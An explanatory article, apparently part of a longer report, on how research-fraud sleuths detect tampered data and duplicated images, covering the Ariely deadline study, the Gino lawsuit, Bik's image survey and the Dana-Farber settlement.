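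**Missing correlations.** People good at finding errors in one text should be good at finding them in the next, and people who like a task usually find it interesting. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

| Measures compared with one another | Old files | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Five ratings of the task, such as liking and interest | −.29 to .18 | .63 to .92 |
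| Errors found in each of the three texts | .03 to .27 | .74 to .90 |
| Minutes reported for each of the three texts | .05 to .17 | .79 to .95 |

Uri and colleagues calculated these correlations after removing differences between the three conditions. Otherwise, someone who invented high numbers for one group and low numbers for another could create a correlation by accident. People who dropped out of the replication scored zero on every text, which would inflate the correlations between texts. But when Hyndman and Bisin counted only people who finished, those correlations all stayed above .66.

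**The old files had too few round numbers.** The students had to estimate how many minutes they spent on each text. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 20 or 30, not 17 or 32. In the replication, 85% of the answers were round, compared with 11.7% in the old files, which is close to the 10% expected by chance. The June 2024 draft also counted numbers ending in 5 as round. By that count, 38 of 180 answers in the old files were round, where chance would give 36, compared with 145 of 162 in the 2024 replication.

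Uri and colleagues could not think of an innocent explanation for all four problems together. They concluded that someone had "severely tampered with or fabricated" the Study 2 data to get the desired results.

### Thirteen grades in Study 1

The evidence on Study 1 is stronger, because Data Colada could check the file against an older version of the paper. The study compared two sections of an MIT course for professionals, who had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other chose their own. The published paper reported that grades were better in the section with fixed deadlines, but that the gap shrank by 59% and was no longer significant when that section was compared only with students who had chosen evenly spaced deadlines. This suggested that the timing of deadlines mattered more than who set them.

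In the section with fixed deadlines, each final grade was a simple average of five component grades, with everyone given 100 for participation. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) applied the same rule to the other section. It matched the recorded grade exactly for 36 of 49 students. The other 13 grades were off by whole numbers of points, from 20 too low to 10 too high.

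Twelve of those 13 differences helped the paper's claim, by raising the grades of students who spread out their deadlines or lowering the grades of those who did not. If each difference had been equally likely to help or hurt, 12 or more would have helped only about once in 585 tries. The section's average was 85.76 with or without the changes.

Uri and colleagues considered innocent explanations. The instructor might have adjusted some grades, for example, or someone might have scrambled part of the file by accident, which has happened twice to one of the Data Colada writers. Then they found a 2001 draft on INSEAD's website. It did not include the claim about students who spread out their deadlines. It also reported a slightly different t statistic, a measure of how large the difference between the two sections was relative to chance variation:

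- with the grades in the file, t = 3.03, as in the published paper;
- with the 13 changes reversed, t = 2.92, as in the 2001 draft.

If the instructor had adjusted the grades during the course, the 2001 draft should already have included the adjusted grades. The match instead suggests that someone changed the grades after the paper first went to the journal. Wertenbroch still had the 2001 reviews, which pointed to a possible motive. A reviewer had asked for evidence that students who chose deadlines similar to the imposed ones did about as well as students who had them imposed. With the changes reversed, the students who chose similar deadlines averaged 84.91, significantly below the 88.76 average in the section with fixed deadlines.

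### What the two authors said

Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering "convincing" and said that much or all of the data were false. He wrote that he had run one early pilot study and helped edit and revise the manuscript, but never had the data behind the published studies. He also defended part of the original idea, citing other research showing that people are willing to put costly limits on their own choices. The critics had both the files and the reviews thanks to Wertenbroch, who had asked Ariely in 2006 to share the data with Hyndman.

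In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data. He wrote that his records and memory were not good enough to answer the questions about experiments from more than two decades ago, and that he would cooperate with the journal. He did not reply to Data Colada's three emails. In a video on August 31, he said that the data "cannot be trusted", that he was not sure how this had happened, and that he would tell people when he had worked it out.

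Both authors agreed to the retraction. Ynetnews reports in *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* that, according to the journal's notice, nobody could confirm that the data were authentic and complete. The finding of tampering came from Data Colada, and Wertenbroch agreed with it. Neither the notice nor the forensic tests establish who changed the data.

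Ethier (2026) reported in *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* that, as of early September, Duke had not said whether it would investigate. The university had already looked into a 2012 paper on dishonesty that Ariely co-wrote and a journal later retracted. Ariely denied fabricating its data. He said Duke's confidential inquiry concluded that he had not knowingly falsified the data but should have vetted them more carefully. Duke has declined to confirm this.

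### The GRIM test

Most of the tests on the deadline study needed the raw data, which critics often cannot get. The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test, devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, needs only an average and the number of people it was calculated from.

Suppose 20 people rate a task from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and an article gives their average as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 69/20 = 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 70/20 = 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so something in the article is wrong.

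The mistake could easily be innocent. If one person skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 give an average of 3.47. If each person's score is the average of three answers, there are 60 answers in all, and a total of 208 also gives 3.47. A critic therefore has to find out how many answers were averaged before suggesting anything worse than careless reporting.

GRIM also misses a lot. With n whole-number answers, possible averages are 1/n apart, so once there are 100 or more answers, every average printed to two decimal places is possible. With one decimal place, ten answers are enough. The test could not have flagged the average of 136.1 errors reported for 20 people in the deadline study, because 2,722 errors divided by 20 is exactly 136.1. It also can't catch someone who invents 20 whole-number answers and calculates the average in a spreadsheet.

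### What forensic statistics can miss and get wrong

The other tests also mainly catch careless fabrication. A person who knew about them could invent data with a modest effect, sensible correlations and many round numbers. Small changes to real data can be even harder to detect. If the Study 1 file had contained only final grades, the 13 changes would probably have gone unnoticed, because they did not alter the section's average. Passing a forensic test is therefore weak evidence that data are genuine.

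Honest data can look suspicious for ordinary reasons. Time estimates may not be round because a computer recorded them and the article described the method badly. Duplicate rows can come from a copy-and-paste mistake. The deadline paper itself prints one section's average grade as 85.67, while the file gives 85.76, which looks like a harmless error, probably from swapping two digits.

Critics can also find something odd in almost any file if they look long enough. Suppose a sleuth runs 20 independent tests, each wrongly flagging honest data 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The problems in the deadline data are much harder to dismiss as false alarms, because they were extreme and the 2001 draft independently supported the finding on Study 1.

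False alarms matter most when sleuths screen many papers and few are fraudulent. Suppose 20 papers in 1,000 contain fabricated data, and a test catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 10 fraudulent papers and about 10 honest ones. A sleuth who publicized every flag would accuse an innocent team about half the time. Raw data, old drafts and the authors' explanations can help tell the two groups apart, if someone has kept the records and will share them.

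## The Gino case: evidence, dismissal and a lawsuit against the critics

Francesca Gino, then a Harvard Business School professor known for research on dishonesty, had filed the lawsuit that was occupying Data Colada's writers when they received the deadline files. The three bloggers, working with a group of early-career researchers who have stayed anonymous, had found what they considered evidence of fraud in four papers she had co-written. They took it to Harvard first and published nothing until the university finished its investigation.

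| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Data Colada takes its concerns about four papers to Harvard Business School |
| June 2023 | With Gino already on unpaid leave, Data Colada publishes four posts, from June 17 to June 30 |
| August 2023 | Gino sues Harvard, her dean and the three bloggers for $25 million |
| September 11, 2024 | A federal judge, Myong Joun, dismisses her claims against the bloggers |
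| May 2025 | Harvard revokes her tenure |
| November 2, 2026 | Joun rules for Harvard on all eight remaining claims |
| November 10, 2026 | Data Colada publishes a post on a fifth paper |
| Late November 2026 | Gino asks Joun to reconsider one of the eight claims |

Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) say in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that they contacted Harvard in the fall of 2021, while The Chronicle of Higher Education's *She Sued the Sleuths Who Found Fraud in Her Data* (2024) puts the first contact in July of that year. The difference matters because Harvard wrote a new misconduct policy that August, and Gino says Harvard wrote it for her case. Journals have since retracted all four papers.

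### The altered ratings in Study 3A

In one of the four, a 2020 paper, Gino, Kouchaki and Casciaro tested whether people feel worse about professional networking when thinking about duties than when thinking about hopes. In Study 3A, 599 online participants wrote about a hope, a duty or an ordinary evening, then imagined making professional contacts at a social event. They rated how strongly this made them feel each of seven feelings, including dirty, inauthentic and ashamed, from 1 (not at all) to 7. Then they described their feelings in five or six words. The paper reported that the duties group felt worst and the hopes group best, as predicted, but did not analyze the words.

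Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) explain in *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* how they worked backward from the only data they had, the file posted online with the paper. They started with the ratings. Someone with no objection to networking would naturally answer 1 seven times, and 92 people in the ordinary-evening group did. Far fewer did so in the duties group, where a surprising number gave all 2s or all 3s. Replacing rows of 1s with rows of 2s and 3s would produce that pattern. The hopes group had many 1s and no very high ratings, so the sleuths suspected, less strongly, that someone had lowered some high ratings to 1s.

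The sleuths tested both ideas using the words participants had written, reasoning that a person who changed the ratings might forget to change the words. Three online workers who did not know the hypothesis or the group assignments scored how positive each person's words were. In the duties group, people whose ratings were all 2s or all 3s had used words as positive as those of people in the other groups whose ratings were all 1s. In the hopes group, 8 of the 38 people with the best possible ratings for networking described it negatively, compared with 1 of 22 in the other two groups. In the words alone, the paper's effect reversed, with the duties group averaging 5.14 out of 7 for positivity and the hopes group 4.74.

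All this was still an inference from one file. Harvard's investigators could get the original export from Qualtrics, the survey platform that had recorded the answers, and a forensic firm compared it with the posted file. The investigators' report, almost 1,300 pages long, became public only because Gino sued. Harvard filed it under seal, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and *The New Yorker* asked the court to release it. In July 2024 Data Colada compared the report's list of changes with its own earlier guesses.

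| Part of the posted file | What the sleuths had inferred | What the original export showed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties group, all 2s and all 3s | Many had been all 1s | 58 of the all 2s and all 18 of the all 3s had been all 1s |
| Duties group, other ratings | No specific claim | 12 more people's ratings had gone up |
| Hopes group | Some very high ratings had become all 1s | 16 people's high ratings had become very low |
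| Questions about future networking | No specific claim | In 64 further rows, only these answers had changed |

The sleuths were right about the main pattern and its direction, and the original ratings did not show the reported effect. They missed some of the changes, and one guess was slightly off, because the ratings of participant 200, in the hopes group, went from an average of about 4.1 to exactly 2, not to a row of 1s.

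The sleuths were also right that someone had tampered with the data from a 2015 study, but they were much less accurate about which rows. They had flagged 20 people who strangely gave "Harvard" as their class year and whose answers strongly favored the hypothesis. According to an exhibit in the lawsuit, as Data Colada read it, the original data had 24 such rows. Only 20 of them reached the published file, and just 8 of those 20 had altered values. The exhibit also showed many changes in rows the sleuths had not flagged.

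### A fifth paper and a co-author's files

The November 2026 post required far less investigation because a co-author supplied the evidence. Adam Grant, who wrote a 2011 article on leadership with Gino and David Hofmann, had asked Data Colada for help checking the data from his collaborations with her. He sent the file behind the published results and, at the bloggers' request, got an earlier file from a research assistant who had helped run the study.

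Teams in that study had ten minutes to fold as many T-shirts as they could. The article reported that outgoing leaders got more out of passive followers, while reserved leaders got more out of active ones. The assistant's file, created in March 2010, recorded how many shirts each person folded. The later file, created that April under the username "Francesca Gino", had the same counts for 130 of the 159 people in both files and different counts for the other 29.

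Some differences could be innocent, since the assistant warned that a few numbers might have been corrected after they were entered in the spreadsheet. But, as with the grades in the deadline study, innocent changes should help the hypothesis only about half the time. Joe and colleagues concluded that small random corrections could not come close to explaining the differences, which they called evidence of fraud. They also found an ordinary weakness in the analysis. Larger teams fold more shirts, and all five of the smaller teams were in conditions where the article predicted low counts. Once they allowed for team size, the difference between leaders of passive teams was no longer statistically significant (p = .176, up from .021).

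### Gino's defense

Gino denies ever altering or falsifying data. After losing tenure, she said, "I did not commit any academic misconduct," and added that Harvard had barred her from discussing the case during its proceedings (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*).

On Study 3A, Gino has argued that the posted file may be the genuine one, and that someone with access to her Qualtrics account may have changed the data in Qualtrics to hurt her. What participants wrote makes this hard to believe. Participant 538 wrote that the event felt "dirty", and this person's answers are all 7s in the Qualtrics export and 1s in the posted file. If Gino's theory were right, the participant's real answers contradicted their own description, and the intruder replaced them with answers that matched it. Across the 104 participants whose impurity ratings differ between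 the files, the ratings in the export fit what people wrote, while those in the posted file run in the opposite direction. According to the forensic firm's report, Gino herself had identified the export as the original data.

She also suggested that a research assistant might have made honest mistakes while cleaning the file. An accident is unlikely to explain changes in 168 rows that strongly favored the hypothesis, but the comparison of the two files doesn't identify who made the changes.

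In October 2023, Gino claimed on her website that Harvard had used the wrong dataset and that she had found the correct one, which matched the published results. Harvard replied that she had fabricated this file. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarizes a report by an expert Harvard hired. According to the report, the file was missing from a 2021 copy of her laptop. It was copied from a USB drive on September 23, 2023, eight days before her announcement, with a 2010 date that the expert believes someone set by hand. Gino took the announcement down but has not withdrawn the claim. Harvard is now suing her for defamation over that claim and has asked the court to punish her for allegedly destroying evidence. Joun has not ruled on either matter.

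Her other arguments concern Harvard's procedure, and some are stronger. The school wrote its new policy in three weeks without consulting the faculty, and the policy let the dean impose penalties such as unpaid leave. Harvard's rules generally set a six-year limit on misconduct allegations, but three of the four papers dated from 2012, 2014 and 2015. Harvard treated them as recent enough because Gino had cited them within the six years. She says Harvard's finding on the 2020 paper relied on a timeline of computer files that its own expert disagreed with. The mismatch between ratings and words doesn't depend on the timeline, though a finding about who caused it might. She also alleged sex discrimination.

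Joun granted Harvard summary judgment, meaning he saw nothing for a jury to decide. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that he thought the timing of the new policy deserved scrutiny but did not prove that Harvard had aimed it at Gino. He found that the two men she compared herself with had faced materially different allegations. Flaherty (2026), in *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*, quotes him as writing that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had revoked her tenure "dishonestly or without a reasonable basis".

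That is a question about Harvard's conduct, and Joun stressed that he had not decided whether Gino committed misconduct. Gino challenges this standard in her motion to reconsider. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that her lawyers argue neither side had proposed it. The lawyers also say that nothing in Harvard's policies on professors requires a court to defer to the university, and that Harvard's own rules require "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct.

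### What the court decided about the blog posts

To win a defamation case in the United States, a plaintiff must generally show that the defendant told someone else a false statement of fact, was at least careless about whether it was true, and caused harm. Even a harsh or unjustified opinion doesn't count if the writer discloses the facts behind it and those facts are not themselves defamatory. The ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) describes this rule, which the group urged Judge Joun to apply before the case became expensive.

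The bloggers' lawyer argued that their posts fit the rule almost perfectly, because the data and analysis were facts that anyone could check and the conclusion that someone had altered the data was an opinion drawn from them (Leif, Joe and Uri, 2024, *Our (First?) Day In Court*). A blogger is fairly safe writing "here is the file, here are 18 rows of 3s with cheerful words beside them, and I think someone changed them", but not "I have seen proof that she faked it", because readers can't judge that proof for themselves.

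The fourth post did contain one claim of the riskier kind, that a source outside Harvard had confirmed that investigators checked the original file and found changes. Readers could not check this until the report came out.

Joun dismissed the claims against the bloggers without deciding whether their posts were true. He ruled that the First Amendment protected their criticisms, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *The (Seemingly) Endless Story* (2024). Byrne's *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (2024) reports that he also treated Gino as a public figure. A public figure has to show that the critics knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and Gino had not plausibly alleged this. Her claim that the bloggers had conspired with Harvard also failed.

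Sleuths can't rely on the public-figure rule. When the cancer researcher Carlos Croce sued David Sanders, a sleuth who had accused him of manipulating data, Sanders pointed out that Croce had described himself as "like the Pope of the genetics of leukemias". The appeals court still declined to treat Croce as a public figure. Sanders won anyway because the court found that his statements were either true or opinion, but the case took almost four years.

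*Defamation Claims Arising from Research Misconduct Cases* (Jaffe, Caron and colleagues, 2025) reviews that case and eight others. Defendants won eight of the nine, but most of them were universities, journals or a newspaper. Only four cases were against the people who had raised the concerns, and the defendants lost one of those. The nine cases were picked to illustrate legal trends, so they can't give a reliable estimate of critics' risk of losing.

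Critics elsewhere may have less protection. In June 2025 a court in Lausanne convicted Solal Pirelli, a software engineer, of defamation over a blog post about manipulated citations in computing conferences. The court held that he had alleged fraud, not just poor work. According to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs*, an appeals court cleared him in January 2026, after the conferences' publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, confirmed the manipulation and retracted 38 papers. Pirelli had the burden of proof, so he was lucky that the publisher finished its investigation in time.

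Pirelli's case also shows that working in computing doesn't protect critics from lawsuits. People who break machine learning defenses are probably protected because their claims, such as that a model misclassifies certain images, don't accuse anyone of dishonesty.

### Who paid for the defense

The bloggers spent more than 1,000 hours on the investigation before the lawsuit began. Getting the claims dismissed took 13 months, even though the case against them never reached discovery, the costly stage when each side must hand over documents.

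Lawyers estimated that the defense would cost between $50,000 and $600,000, depending on how far the case went. Simine Vazire and colleagues gave those figures in *Support Data Colada's Legal Defense*, a public fundraiser. Vazire's journal later retracted the deadline study. The fundraiser reached its $250,000 goal in under two days and eventually raised $378,871 from 3,462 donors. The organizers promised to return whatever the bloggers did not need.

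The bloggers' universities at first agreed to pay only part of the legal fees. By September 2023 all three had said they would support them through at least the initial stage, according to Data Colada's *Thank You*. The bloggers wrote that the donations let them choose how to fight the case without worrying about the bill. They expected to pay little or nothing themselves, but few sleuths have the backing of three universities and thousands of donors. In 2024 an investor pledged $1 million in legal aid for other sleuths (Else, 2024, *New legal aid fund for sleuths*).

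After winning, the bloggers asked Joun to make Gino and her former lawyers reimburse their legal costs. He refused in July 2025 because, although he had found her defamation claims weak, he did not think the bloggers had shown that she sued in bad faith. The Swiss appeals court, by contrast, ordered Pirelli's accuser to pay him about 27,000 francs.

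## Cancer research: duplicated images and the Dana-Farber settlement

Critics of the deadline study and of Gino's papers needed data files, but in cancer research a critic can often start with only the published article, because much of the evidence consists of photographs of proteins, cells and mice. Anyone with the article can look for the same photograph under labels that describe different experiments. If it appears twice in this way, at least one label is wrong.

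### What image sleuths look for

Many of these photographs are Western blots, which show how much of a particular protein a sample contains. A researcher loads several samples side by side at the top of a gel, and an electric current pulls each sample's proteins down its own lane, the small ones fastest. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein being measured, which shows up as a dark band. A darker band means more protein. A second strip usually shows a protein such as beta-actin, which cells contain in fairly steady amounts. This strip, the loading control, is meant to show that every lane got the same amount of material.

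Suppose a paper reports that a drug removes a protein from tumor cells and stops the cells from spreading. It shows blots of treated and untreated cells, and microscope pictures of both. A sleuth would look for three problems:

- **Straight duplication.** The beta-actin strip for the drug experiment is identical to the strip for a different experiment, or one microscope picture appears under both "treated" and "untreated".
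- **Duplication with a shift or rotation.** The "treated" and "untreated" pictures share a strip of cells along one edge, so they are overlapping views of a single dish. Or a blot reappears two lanes further along, or upside down.
- **Alteration inside an image.** The same band occurs twice in one blot, a patch with a different background covers part of it, or one cluster of cells appears several times in a single photograph.

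Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, sorted images in this way. They thought straight duplication was the most likely to be innocent, since someone inserting two similar pictures can easily insert one of them twice. It can also conceal a control that nobody ran. Shifted, rotated and altered images are somewhat more likely to involve misconduct, because making them takes conscious effort. Overlapping views can still have an innocent explanation, such as a mislabeled file from a session in which someone photographed the same dish several times. It is harder to imagine someone copying one band into another lane by accident, though in one of the survey's examples of this, the journal issued a correction rather than a retraction.

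The details of a duplication can help distinguish error from intent. Brookes, drawing on about 15 years of finding such images, treats rotation by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees as highly suggestive of intent in *Misconduct Detection* (2025). An accident also becomes less likely with each additional change between two copies, such as a flip, a resize or new colors. One or two duplications in a career may mean little, but the same problem across many years and many different co-authors is much harder to excuse.

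Sleuths mostly use ordinary office and photo software. Raising the contrast brings out seams where someone has joined pieces of different blots. Laying one picture over another in a contrasting color shows whether the two match pixel by pixel. A band pasted in from elsewhere may also be a slightly different black from its neighbors. A seam alone proves little, since researchers sometimes cut out lanes they don't need. Elisabeth Bik, the microbiologist who led the survey, and her colleagues did not count seams as a problem, though she recently had to correct one of her own papers because of a seam.

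### The survey of 20,621 papers

Bik and colleagues searched 40 journals for papers containing the words "Western blot" and collected 20,621, published from 1995 to 2014. Bik checked the photographs in every paper by eye, spending about a minute on each paper, or some 340 hours in total. When something looked wrong, she adjusted the colors to check, and her two co-authors then examined the figure independently. A paper counted only if all three agreed, as they did for 90.4% of the papers she had picked out.

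They ended up with 782 papers, or 3.8%.

| Most serious duplication in the paper | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight duplication | 230 | 29.4% |
| Shift or rotation | 356 | 45.5% |
| Alteration inside an image | 196 | 25.1% |

They judged that at least half of the 782 papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation, which would be roughly 2% of all the papers they examined. They based this judgment on how the images looked, and nobody checked it against laboratory notebooks.

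The 3.8% includes honest mistakes and leaves out invented numbers, images reused from other papers and whatever Bik missed, so it is not a fraud rate. It also varies widely by journal. The rate was 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology* and 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects images before publishing them. Inspection probably helps keep the rate low, though authors with bad images may also learn to submit elsewhere.

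Journals rejected the survey four or five times before it appeared, Bik recalls in Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026). So many people did not believe the one-minute reading that the team removed that detail. Bik had reported most of the 782 papers to their journals in 2015. By 2026, journals had retracted 177, corrected 256 and attached an expression of concern (a warning that a paper may be unreliable) to another 42. In total, 475 papers, or about 61%, had received a notice, and the other 307 had not.

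### Sholto David's post about Dana-Farber

The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, a Harvard affiliate, received more than $160 million from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2023. Sholto David, the British sleuth with thousands of PubPeer comments, came across its researchers while between jobs. He had been writing about a surgeon at another cancer center and moved on to the surgeon's co-authors, then to their co-authors.

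On January 2, 2024, the research integrity blog For Better Science published *Dana-Farberications at Harvard University* (David, 2024), which examined papers by Dana-Farber's president, Laurie Glimcher, its chief operating officer, William Hahn, and two other senior researchers, Irene Ghobrial and Kenneth Anderson. Most of the examples are blots with repeated bands. David found three duplications in the first figure of a paper that used bone marrow from patients and healthy volunteers. In another paper, pictures of mice from one treatment group reappeared in a different group. David also thought that someone had built nearly an entire figure by scanning a few mice repeatedly and labeling the scans as different treatments and dates. The tone is mocking throughout, with jokes about the researchers' names.

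The institute answered in less than three weeks. Paulus and Ravi reported in *The Harvard Crimson* that, by the institute's count, David had raised concerns about 57 papers:

- Its own researchers had primary responsibility for the possible errors in 38. It was seeking retraction of 6 and correction of 31, and was still examining one.
- The questioned data in 16 came from other laboratories, whose heads it was contacting.
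- It found the allegations about the remaining 3 unsupported.

The institute had reached a view on 40 papers and agreed that 37 needed fixing. But its research integrity officer, Barrett Rollins, said that image discrepancies are not evidence of intent to deceive and that such errors are often unintentional. Rollins had co-written some of the papers and stayed out of those reviews.

People had posted a few of the complaints on PubPeer more than ten years earlier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *6 studies to be retracted by scientists at Harvard-affiliated cancer hospital* (2024). Smithsonian Magazine's *Top Harvard Cancer Institute Will Retract Six Studies* reports that Rollins told *The Wall Street Journal* the institute had known about many of the papers before the post. If so, its researchers may have already started some of the corrections, which makes it hard to say how much the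 post sped things up.

Brookes has some evidence that publicity makes journals more likely to correct or retract papers. He ran a blog on suspicious images until legal threats closed it in 2013. By then he had posted on 274 papers and had 220 more waiting. Journals later corrected or retracted the papers he had posted on about seven times as often as those still waiting. That is a large difference, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, since a blogger might well publish the worst cases first.

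### The False Claims Act and the $15 million

David then sued, which sleuths rarely do. The US False Claims Act penalizes those who obtain federal money through false statements, and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates. If the government recovers money, the person who sued gets a share of up to 30%. A defendant who loses may have to pay triple the government's losses.

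The law applies to research because scientists describe earlier results when they apply for grants, and institutions promise to follow the grant's terms. If an application relies on a paper with falsified images and doesn't disclose the falsification, the government can argue that it paid because of a false statement. David's complaint, filed on April 22, 2024, listed 95 papers and tied some of them to particular NIH grants.

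Dana-Farber settled in December 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets out the amounts:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dana-Farber to the government, before interest | $15,000,000 |
| Part of that sum counted as restitution | $8,571,428.57 |
| Government to David, 17.5% of the settlement | $2,625,000 |
| Dana-Farber to David's lawyers, on top of the settlement | $328,498.53 |

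The settlement total is 1.75 times the restitution. *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, uses the restitution as a guide to the losses the government claimed. Triple damages would then have been about $25.7 million. Dana-Farber got credit for cooperating, including by volunteering further allegations that the government did not have.

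The institute admitted that its researchers had used six grants for work that led to 14 publications with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that the scientist in charge had not supervised them sufficiently. It also admitted that another scientist had won four grants with applications that discussed a 2015 article in *Nature Medicine* without disclosing that it had similar problems. These facts fall short of fraud. The journal corrected the article's images twice in 2024, and the government treated the same images as grounds for getting its money back.

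The agreement does not name the two scientists or establish who altered the images, and it leaves the government free to pursue individuals. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, describes the claims as "allegations only", with no determination of liability. David's supporters can fairly say that the institute confirmed bad images in 14 publications and paid for them, but not that anyone has proved who was dishonest.

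People who bring these cases are often insiders. In an earlier case against Duke University, which settled for $112.5 million, the whistleblower was a former laboratory technician. David, however, had never worked at Dana-Farber. His lawyer, Eugenie Reich, says in Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) that most of the evidence had been publicly visible for years. David contributed by connecting the images to the grants. The Dana-Farber case took 20 months, while such cases usually take at least about three years.

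Other sleuths may bring similar lawsuits. Grove (2026) reports in *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud* that, according to Reich, more whistleblowers have come forward since the settlement, though Reich takes such cases and has a reason to say so. But these lawsuits work only where US federal money paid for the research, and defendants have recently challenged in court the provision that lets private parties bring them.

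### Easy targets and famous ones

People often complain that sleuths go after famous people and easy mistakes. David did pick famous people, turning to Dana-Farber's top leaders once he had noticed suspicious papers from the institute. The 57 papers he flagged therefore can't show how common bad images are there, or whether the institute is worse than other cancer centers.

When a paper has duplicated images, checking other papers by the same authors is a sensible way to find more. After flagging papers with duplications, Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 others by the same first and last authors. They found duplications in 11.1%, almost three times the rate in the main survey. Prestigious journals had slightly lower rates than others, so a sleuth who only wanted a high count would do better to check less prestigious ones.

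Checking every paper in a defined set can answer the complaint. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) did this in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. They had originally planned to review animal experiments on brain injury after a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, yet doctors have no effective treatment for patients. The team found this implausible, so they dropped the original question and examined the images in all 608 papers.

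They found problems in 243 papers, or 40%, and nobody had flagged 231 of those before. They had suspected 250, but cleared seven after hearing from authors or editors or looking again. By July 2025, journals had retracted 19 of the 243 and corrected 55, but nine of the corrected papers still had image problems.

The 40% can't be applied to biomedicine as a whole, because it comes from one small field that grew very fast, and surveys of other sets of papers have found rates from about 4% to just over 25%. Aquarius and colleagues also looked for images shared between different papers, which the 2016 survey did not do. Still, a grudge against famous scientists can't explain their result.

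The charge that sleuths look for easy mistakes is harder to dismiss. Duplicated images are easy to see, so they get more attention than invented numbers, which may do more damage. A duplicated image also doesn't settle whether a paper's conclusion is true, as breaking a defense does, because it only removes some of the evidence. Boaz Tirosh, lead author on a 2005 paper in David's post, defended its figures and said that several other studies had confirmed the main finding, which could be true even if a figure were wrong.

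Tirosh's co-author Hidde Ploegh objected that it is too easy to make such accusations anonymously without asking the authors first, and that this creates an undeserved suspicion of wrongdoing. David had signed his post, but many PubPeer critics use pseudonyms. Brookes advises against contacting the authors first, because that gives a guilty author time to destroy the original files. He recommends wording criticism as Bik does. She writes that two images are more similar than one would expect by chance and asks the authors to explain. Brookes used to prefer calling things fraud, which he now regrets.

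### Software and volunteers

Bik can spot two matching blots in one paper but says she can't remember the pictures in a million others. Imagetwin, software that David used in addition to checking by eye, compares each picture in a paper with the rest of that paper and with a database of about 75 million scientific images. Of the 243 problem papers on brain injury, 133 shared an image with a different paper. A person reading them one at a time would have missed most of these matches.

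The programs raise false alarms and miss real duplications. Brookes lists several kinds of false alarm, including an enlarged detail printed beside the full picture, a preprint matched with its own published version, and stock images from a public protein atlas that many cancer papers use legitimately. Imagetwin missed some duplications that Aquarius and colleagues found by eye, and it can return different results for a whole PDF and for a single high-resolution figure from it. People therefore have to check what the software flags, and a paper with no flags may still contain duplicated images. Brookes describes a journal that rejected a complaint because a rival program, Proofig, had found nothing, although critics on PubPeer had already documented widespread problems in the paper.

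Publishers have begun to use the same tools before publication. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* explains that one publisher, the American Society for Microbiology, adopted Imagetwin because catching a bad figure early takes much less staff time than correcting or retracting a paper.

A few people, working in their spare time, still do most of the checking of published papers. Mu Yang's reports alone have led to more than 300 retractions since 2022, according to Grove. Journals worldwide retracted more than 5,000 papers in the first eight months of 2025, often after sleuths had commented on them, though nobody has counted how many of the retractions began that way.

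Persistence can lead to retractions. Bik's (2026) notes from a research integrity conference in May 2026 describe what happened to one batch of 25 papers that a speaker's team had reported two and a half years earlier. Journals had retracted 19, ten of them within a year, corrected one and put an expression of concern on another. Some editors had taken no action because the authors assured them that the images did not overlap, though the editors could have checked this by looking at the images.

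### Images with nothing to match

All these methods work only when an image has been reused. If someone fakes a result by copying a real photograph, a sleuth or a program can find the original. But an image generator can make a new blot for every experiment, leaving no original to find. According to the American Society for Microbiology's article, paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated or worthless papers to researchers who need publications) already use AI-generated figures, which are extremely hard to detect without equally powerful software.

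Fakers could avoid duplication before image generators existed, but it took more care. Aquarius and colleagues point out that a researcher can photograph two separate areas of one tissue slide and present them as two different animals. If the areas don't overlap, a sleuth may be suspicious but has no duplication to point to. Generators let anyone make any number of fakes without detectable duplication. If a future survey found fewer duplications than Bik's, it could mean that authors had become more careful, or only that dishonest authors had changed their methods.

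Sleuths disagree about how much this matters. Yang told Grove there is no way to keep up with the paper mills now that AI has made passable articles so easy to produce. Reese Richardson, who studies scientific fraud at Northwestern University, thinks the bigger problem is publishers who don't act on what sleuths have already found. The 307 papers from the 2016 survey that still carry no notice support Richardson's view, because one person needed only about a minute to detect each.

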